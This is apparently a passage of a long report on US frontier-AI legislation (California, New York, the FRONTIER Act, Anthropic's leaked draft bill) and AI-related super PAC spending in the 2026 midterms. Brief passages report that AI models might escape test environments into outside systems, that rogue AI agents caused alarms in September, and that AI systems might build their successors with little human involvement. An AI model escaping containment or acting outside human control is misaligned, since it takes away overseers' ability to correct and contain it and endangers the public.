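|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
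| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Bores and Gounardes did keep some useful provisions in New York's law. Its deadline for incident reports is a fifth as long as California's, and a permanent office can build the expertise to notice when a company's published policy is inadequate. The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the office will work. Illinois also passed a frontier safety law in 2026.

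### The 99–1 vote

California and New York could pass these laws only because Congress had not barred states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved President Trump's tax bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium, which angered White House officials at a time when most technology companies were courting them. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

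On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the tax bill. Groups with EA ties, including Encode AI, had campaigned for this, but they were a small part of the opposition. Attorneys general from both parties, many of whom had AI laws to enforce, also objected. So did trade unions, children's safety groups, Steve Bannon and 17 Republican governors, who disliked losing power to Washington. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill in the House, said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* adds that the provision might have failed anyway, because Republicans were using a budget procedure that allows only measures related to federal spending.

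The moratorium had more support than the margin suggests. Four Republicans and all 47 Democrats would have been enough to remove it, and for a while its supporters seemed close to a deal. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects its musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, but abandoned it the night before the vote. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, nearly all its supporters, including Cruz, voted to remove it. The decisive votes came from Republicans concerned about songwriters, children and states' rights, so the moratorium would probably have failed even without effective altruists.

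Its supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the defence bill late in 2025. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Republicans and Democrats criticised the order. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's attempts over the following year was a statute.

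Overriding state laws, which lawyers call preemption, requires an act of Congress. Outside the budget procedure, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, calculated that Republicans would have needed about seven Democrats. They therefore had to offer Democrats something in return, most obviously federal safety rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill. Part of it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Carson called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan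 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The sponsors then split their draft into separate bills. The one about catastrophic risks, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), arrived on 23 July with three sponsors from each party. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks, and must report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.
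- A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows it.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the company must also retain an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, with access to its records at any time.

The yearly audit would check whether a company keeps its own rules, while the verification organisation would judge whether those rules are good enough. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to stop developing, releasing or using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal if the danger continued. Ignoring an order could cost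 $10 million a day.

Neither California nor New York has given its officials this power. The Act would also have restored the outside audits that were dropped from SB 53. Its main weakness as a safety law is that verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that believes its next model will cure cancer could use that test to justify a great deal of risk.

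In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. According to Trahan's summary, this restriction targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their rules on protecting children and how people use AI, among other things.

The bill clearly resembles what METR proposed in 2023, but some of its supporters came from outside the safety movement. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised it for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. Large companies may also like a single national rule that they can afford to follow, and OpenAI's lobbyists backed the bill's regulatory provisions, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary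 by amuseonx that cites the Washington Examiner.

By autumn the Act had not reached the House floor, partly for procedural reasons. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the original draft involved as many as eight committees, so its drafters divided it. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing there in November and a vote on a combined package in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess so that the House could vote on AI safeguards, but Congress went home to campaign.

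Members also disagreed about the substance. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted government officials to review the most advanced models and thought private audits were not enough. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz were drafting a separate bill on catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

Members of Congress had also introduced simpler proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the same month as the FRONTIER Act. According to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), it would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. California's legislature had approved much the same requirement in SB 1047 two years earlier. The most far-reaching proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban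 superintelligent AI. None of these bills had become law by early December.

### Trahan rewrites the bargain

After Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, Trahan no longer needed to offer as much. On 19 November she released an outline of a new version with what she calls "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the federal one would now stay in force. The July version would have overridden those laws too.

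The new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

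Trahan's rewrite is better for the states and for people who fear that Congress will legislate once and then fall behind. But it removes the part of the bill that appealed to industry. If Congress sets only minimum standards, companies will still have to follow stricter rules in California or New York, so they gain little from helping the bill pass.

The Act would still be hard to pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires with it. In the next Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats, easily enough to pass the Act there, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto it. Some Republicans may be willing to help. One of them, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, co-chairs the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*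 (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Anthropic's draft bill

While the House was in recess, Anthropic was circulating a bill of its own. Politico obtained the confidential draft and published it on 16 October 2026. Anthropic said the draft put a framework it had been promoting since June into legal language. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

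Anthropic's draft had the same basic parts as the FRONTIER Act: published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside evaluators and a way to stop a dangerous model. The largest difference was that the FRONTIER Act let the Secretary of Commerce issue a stop order and defend it afterwards, while the draft, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026), required the department to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the danger was imminent and explain why no milder measure would do. No other federal agency could suspend a model on its own.

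Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. A developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on their findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also work for the companies they assess, but they could lose their licences for poor assessments. Anthropic's draft would also give officials almost no power to write detailed rules later.

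Mother Jones and others attacked the threshold Anthropic's draft set for blocking a model, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That is a high bar, but the rival FRONTIER Act used the same figures, and both took them from California. The government could have acted before any damage happened, but it would have had to prove to a judge that the damage was imminent, which was a more serious obstacle than the threshold.

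Some of the angriest critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill had EA ties. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, wrote that it had made him "viscerally angry" and would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law. He objected most to the combination of two provisions, one that seemed to stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model and another that made it very hard for the federal government to do so. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, made a similar complaint. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" but thought that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects these reactions and concludes that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety.

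Bores made the most damaging objection, because he held Anthropic to its own standard. In June the company had written that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. Bores argued that the draft was weaker than that framework, and in places weaker than existing state law, yet would still override the states. He also asked how anyone could think a proposal from June was enough after the events of the summer, including the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei had warned in June that government action was at least a year behind AI's progress.

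Anthropic had reason to fear giving the executive branch the power to stop a model. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February, and in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a judge involved if they expected a president to abuse the power. A hostile Commerce Department could also refuse to license evaluators it disliked, perhaps including METR. But distrust of the federal government is a poor reason to take power away from the states, because that would leave the federal government as the only one able to stop a model.

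Cimino replied on 18 October, two days after the leak. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds. He also promised proposals to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. He defended parts of the draft that critics had overlooked, which would let a court halt a model's use inside the company and require developers to report a model that escaped its test environment and got into outside systems.

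thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that the power over internal use is a big improvement. He still thinks the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, and that Anthropic had no need to offer such a compromise when the politics were moving towards stricter rules. The draft had critics on the other side as well. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said its definition of a frontier system would catch much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

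On 30 November Amodei changed the company's position more clearly. He wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also proposed requiring companies to give evaluators employee-like access, letting the government block unsafe models, and perhaps making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. This came 11 days after Trahan adopted a floor and four weeks after the Democrats' victory, so Anthropic may simply have been accepting what the next Congress was likely to want. He called the proposal an early outline, and Anthropic's commitment to it will be clearer once it can be seen whether the company lobbies for it as hard as it did for the draft.

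The episode is the best available test of whether a company with EA ties will support laws that advance the movement's aims. Anthropic included outside evaluation and incident reporting in its draft, which is more than its rivals had done. But when a safety measure would have given officials real power over the company, Anthropic chose the weaker version, much as it had asked Wiener to do in 2024. Most of the people who got it to reconsider were outside the company, and several of them came from the EA movement.

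| Bill | EA-affiliated backers | Main demand | Outcome by early December 2026 | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, audits | Vetoed in September 2024 | The new agency and most pre-harm penalties, then the whole bill |
| SB 53 (California) | Encode AI, Secure AI Project | Published safety policies, incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Outside audits |
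| RAISE Act (New York) | Encode AI | No release of unreasonably risky models | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | The release ban and 90% of the maximum penalties |
| State-law moratorium (Congress) | Encode AI and Anthropic, both against it | Let states keep regulating AI | Removed by the Senate, 99–1, in July 2025 | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | None known among its sponsors | Licensed verifiers, emergency orders | No House vote; Trahan is rewriting it | Perhaps its Republican co-author |
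| AI Kill Switch Act (Congress) | None known | Ability to shut systems down | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft (Congress) | Anthropic | Outside evaluators, court orders to stop a model | Anthropic has promised to revise it | Licensing and direct emergency orders, compared with the FRONTIER Act |

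## Campaign spending and the 2026 midterms

Alex Bores, who wrote the New York bill, lost his 2026 race for Congress, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill, won his. People with ties to effective altruism supported both men through direct donations and through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

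### An expensive defeat in Oregon

The first large attempt to put an effective altruist in Congress came in 2022, when Carrick Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked on AI policy at Oxford and at CSET, the Georgetown centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and had never held office. He campaigned mostly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a super PAC financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million on the race, an unusually large sum for a House primary. That was around $800 for each of the roughly 13,000 votes Flynn received. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, beat him by about 37% to 18%.

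The money made Flynn well known, but it became the main thing people knew about him. His rivals asked why a cryptocurrency billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about one seat in Oregon, and Flynn had few local supporters who could answer for him. On the same day, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina state senator who already had a local following, won her House primary with about $1 million in support from the same committee.

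### Two networks with opposite aims

Four years later, there were super PACs devoted to AI policy. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favoured light federal rules that would override state laws. Its main funders were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission.

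Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and to frighten other politicians. The threat depends on having plenty of money left for the next target. Leading the Future said donors had committed $140 million, but it had collected only $75 million by the end of June 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). It went on to spend at least $54 million and finished with just over $20 million. Those two sums roughly equal what it had collected by June, so nearly half of the promised money seems never to have reached its super PACs.

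Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network in November 2025. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stricter AI rules and does not have to name its donors. Three super PACs work with it: Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and Public First, which backs candidates from either party.

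### How much came from Anthropic

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Scripps News reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the group's $80 million, but this compares Anthropic's total after the July gift with the group's total from before it. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had already passed $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million, or at most a quarter. The July gift brought the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40%. Anthropic was the largest known donor, but others supplied most of the money at least until July.

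Anthropic also barred Public First from using the company's donations to influence any candidate's election, but few people knew this at first. In February, Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the gift as strengthening the fight against Leading the Future, and many other reporters assumed the same. Anthropic disclosed the restriction that spring, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First, because politicians thought a very rich company would defend them.

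The restriction matters less than it sounds. Anthropic's money can pay for ads that praise a politician's stance on AI without telling anyone how to vote, and Public First Action ran such an ad for Representative Josh Gottheimer. It can also free other donors' money for campaigns, because tax rules generally require a nonprofit of this kind to spend less than half its budget on elections. Each dollar Anthropic gives for public education therefore lets the group spend nearly another dollar from other donors on candidates.

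Some of the other donors have clear ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei, who signed the 10% pledge, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, and five other Anthropic employees gave more than $2 million in total. The first six people to give directly to the network's super PACs included Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren of Anthropic and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* links these donors as a group to the EA and Bay Area AI safety communities, which overlap but are not the same. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000, but a job in AI is no evidence of a tie to EA. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funded an allied committee and has no known tie to EA.

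Nobody outside Public First Action can classify the rest. By April, the group had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. Transformer points out that this is awkward for a group whose first demand of AI companies is transparency, and that Leading the Future's super PAC names all of its donors. Cohen said the practice "seems pretty standard", which is true in Washington but does little to justify it.

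### Direct gifts from employees

AI company employees also gave directly to candidates. The law limits such gifts to $3,500 per election, but the candidate controls the money and can spend it on staff and rallies as well as advertisements. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, so there were only about 70 donors. Bores received $186,000 of the total and Wiener more than $110,000. Employees of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Redwood Research also gave to them.

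OpenAI's employees gave less. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that the biggest donors among them had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, even though Brockman was paying for the campaign against him. Not all EA-affiliated donors favour Democrats. Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who has signed the 10% pledge, had begun giving to Republican causes by October.

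### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, is so safely Democratic that the June primary effectively chose its representative. Leading the Future picked Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was far from the favourite. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was a tool of the effective altruism movement (*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, 2025). Bores replied that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

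The group's first advertisement against him said that he was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried". Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls this inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had funded EA groups before his arrest, but that does not mean Bores's support came from Bankman-Fried's money. Flynn, by contrast, had a direct connection to Bankman-Fried. Later advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir and for taking donations from its employees.

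In February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was putting in its first $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the end of the race, Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million and Public First about $15 million. Larsen's committee added $3.3 million for Bores, and Dream NYC, whose backers include AI workers and people with links to EA, added $2.5 million.

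Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, by roughly 39% to 35%. Lasher was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had worked for Governor Kathy Hochul. Nadler and Hochul both endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million into supporting him. With that money included, the two sides had fairly similar resources, and most of the party establishment also backed Lasher.

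It is unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Independent polls had him nine points behind in April and within four points in May. But Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates faded, so the attacks may not have caused Bores's rise. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that the attacks made him nationally known and drew in much of the money that supporters of AI safety spent on him. There is no separate evidence that the Bankman-Fried advertisement changed votes, and any damage it did was not enough to stop Bores from becoming Lasher's closest rival.

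Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Lasher, who had promised to support a national moratorium on data centres and told the AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The campaign was meant to warn politicians, but donors may have drawn the clearer lesson from it. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected, and the group's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again.

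### Why the win rates mislead

Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates (59%) won in November. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published a Bloomberg report on the results.

Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates who were going to win anyway, and it did not persuade voters more often. In May, for example, it announced support for front-runners in Republican strongholds such as Oklahoma and Louisiana, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

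Supporting a candidate who is sure to win can make sense for a donor who wants a grateful congressman, but gratitude doesn't guarantee agreement on policy. American Mission, the Republican arm of the Leading the Future network, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then came out for the kind of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. The network also supported the congressional candidate Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, so its support is not a reliable sign that a candidate opposes regulation.

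| Candidate | Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York 12th, primary | Public First, $15 million for; Leading the Future, $8 million against | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina, primary | Public First, over $1.6 million for | Won |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California 11th | Public First, $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | Public First, for | Won |
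| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future for him, Public First for his opponent | Won |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future, about $590,000 for | Lost |
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | Two committees linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for | Lost |

Estimates of total spending also differ. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites federal records that put all spending by AI-focused super PACs for or against candidates at $72.3 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's figure of $79 million. The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million. The first two figures would leave out spending on overheads, issue advertisements and state races such as Donalds's, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

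### What the money changed

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and party explains most of Public First's record. The Democrats it backed in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California won, while the Republicans it backed in Texas, Alabama and Florida lost, although the same network supported them all. Two of its Republicans did win, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Ricketts also had nearly $12 million in help from Fairshake.

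Public First probably made little difference to which party won Rutinel's race in Colorado. He was challenging a Republican in a closely divided district, in a year when Republicans lost far safer seats. As a state legislator he had helped write Colorado's AI law, and he made that record central to his campaign, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The law is mainly about discrimination by automated systems, a subject that EA's critics had accused the movement of pushing aside. Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Republicans had no chance there, so the contest was over which sort of Democrat would hold the seat. Wiener had represented the city in the state senate for a decade, so he was already well established when the money arrived.

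AI money is more likely to have changed the result of Foushee's primary in March. She narrowly beat Nida Allam, a progressive, and $1.6 million could easily have decided such a close race. Both candidates were Democrats, so a national swing towards the party can't explain the result. But Allam was hardly an ally of the AI industry, and her votes on regulation might not have differed much from Foushee's. The gain for AI safety may have been a congresswoman who already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI and would know what to ask for.

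Two other committees that wanted regulation, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had an even better record. They opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage warns, however, that most of these candidates were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat who lost to a challenger whom Guardrails Alliance supported. The committees' supporters include teachers' unions, tech workers and Democratic donors, and their main concern is who controls AI rather than the risk of extinction.

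Spending on the other side also fared badly, including money from outside the AI industry. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, including $205 million on a losing Senate race in Texas, and Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat although the crypto industry spent $64 million against him. The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes the result mainly to the cost of living and the war in Iran. It would be odd to credit effective altruists with Leading the Future's losses when so many other big spenders also lost.

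Public First may have reassured politicians. A legislator who supported AI safety rules in 2026 knew that somebody would answer an attack by Leading the Future. Carson had promised that no official would "stand alone". This influence is hard to measure because it consists mostly of people not changing their minds. Public opinion also gave legislators reason to support the rules, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thought members of Congress would be much more afraid of voters than of the industry's spending.

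### Angry voters and data centres

Americans were uneasy about AI well before the campaign. In a November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman, 32% were confident about AI and only 17% wanted more of it in everyday life. But in the autumn of 2026, the pollster David Shor still ranked it 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime, as thezvi reported. This was after a week in which its importance had risen as much as in the previous year. In the same research, 64% said AI could plausibly threaten humanity's survival.

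The exit polls suggest that the issue mattered much more. In NBC's, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The two findings can be partly reconciled because Shor ranked AI against 38 other issues, whereas a voter asked directly about data centres can call them a major factor without thinking them more important than petrol prices. The economy, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher among voters' concerns.

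Data centres hurt some candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and that Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) cites survey research in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party loyalty. That is better evidence than a list of winners, though people who dislike data centres may also dislike Republicans for other reasons. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll also opposed a new data centre near them, but still mostly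 voted Republican.

Effective altruists did little to cause this anger. People objected to higher electricity bills, the strain on local resources and the threat to their jobs, and many did so before Public First existed. EA-affiliated people had a larger part in the September alarms about rogue AI agents, which may have added to the anger late in the campaign.

The anger gives supporters of AI safety more allies in Congress, but those allies have their own priorities. A member who won by opposing a data centre has a clear mandate to make companies pay for their electricity or to stop construction, but a much vaguer one to license auditors or regulate how companies use AI to build its successors. The two causes partly overlap, since a shortage of data centres would slow AI development, and Bores had combined them with plans for safety testing and payments to displaced workers. After the election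 Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, asked the new House majority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", some of whom had helped to pay for the campaign for AI safety.

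## Explanations for the difference between companies and legislatures

Anthropic adopted a safety policy in the same month that METR published the idea for one. Effective altruists and their allies have been asking Congress for rules on frontier AI since 2023, but it has not yet passed a law. Much of this difference arises because a company needs far fewer people to agree before it acts. That does not explain why OpenAI's directors failed in 2023 despite having all the votes they needed, or why companies with few EA ties adopted the movement's ideas.

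### How many people must agree

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, as NDTV Profit explains. That is four of seven seats, and three people can fill them if the five trustees decide by majority, though they may need a committee's consent for the fourth. A federal law needs 218 votes in the House of Representatives when every member votes, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Most bills also need 60 senators to end a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote. Passing such a bill therefore takes at least 279 people, compared with three trustees at Anthropic.

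Opponents of a Senate bill can usually filibuster twice, first over whether to take it up and then over the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. In July 2026 even the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, stalled despite a vote of 50 to 46 in its favour, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*.

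The table shows the smallest number of people who could take each decision if every member voted.

| Decision | People who must agree |
|---|---|
| Electing most of Anthropic's board | 3 of 5 trustees, perhaps with a committee's consent |
| Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 | 4 of 6 directors |
| Issuing a presidential order | 1 |
| Passing a California law | 63 (21 senators, 41 assembly members, the governor) |
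| Passing a New York law | 109 (32 senators, 76 assembly members, the governor) |
| Passing a federal law | 279 (218 representatives, 60 senators, the president) |
| Passing a federal law over a veto | 357 (290 representatives, 67 senators) |

Electing directors gives Anthropic's trustees only indirect influence over what the company builds, much as electing senators gives voters only indirect influence over laws. If the trustees wanted Anthropic to hold back a model, they would have to find four directors who agreed, and those directors would have to persuade or replace Dario Amodei. The staff would then have to go along with it. When four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman, the staff did not go along with it, and the directors took him back.

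A fairer comparison is between company executives and presidents, who can both give orders themselves. A few executives were probably enough to postpone Anthropic's training run in November 2026. A president can act almost as easily, as Joe Biden's order on AI and Donald Trump's revocation of it showed. The large gap is therefore between executives, whether in companies or in government, and legislatures, which companies don't have.

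Decisions that only a few people have to approve are also easy to reverse. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without the agreement of anyone outside the company. California's SB 53 requires much less of developers, but no developer can repeal it. The state laws passed in such weak forms partly because they needed a governor's signature, and Gavin Newsom and Kathy Hochul could each refuse to sign until the bill was closer to what they wanted.

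The obstacles to passing a bill in Congress help effective altruists when they want to stop one. Normally 41 senators can block a bill, which has made it hard for Republicans to override state AI laws. Effective altruists look much weaker in Congress if one counts only the laws they wanted and not the ones they helped prevent.

### What experts can withhold

Political scientists have long studied how experts without votes affect policy. In *Introduction: epistemic communities and international policy coordination*, Haas (1992) argued that governments facing complex and uncertain problems turn to networks of specialists, which he called epistemic communities, and that control over knowledge gives these specialists power.

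In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that AI safety has become an epistemic community. They examined how it forms through web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and traced its founding ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of threats to human survival. They argue that it will continue to influence debates about AI because its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

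The effective altruism movement has had experts in both Congress and AI companies, but it has been more successful in the companies. Experts have more leverage there because a company that ignores its researchers may lose the people who make its product, whereas a senator who ignores an adviser loses only some advice.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) gives an example unrelated to EA. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the Pentagon, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes this partly to the shortage of skilled people. He quotes Demis Hassabis, who said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around" and that individual researchers therefore had a lot of power. Google's managers and the Pentagon seem to have thought that only they had to agree, but the staff had something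 close to a veto.

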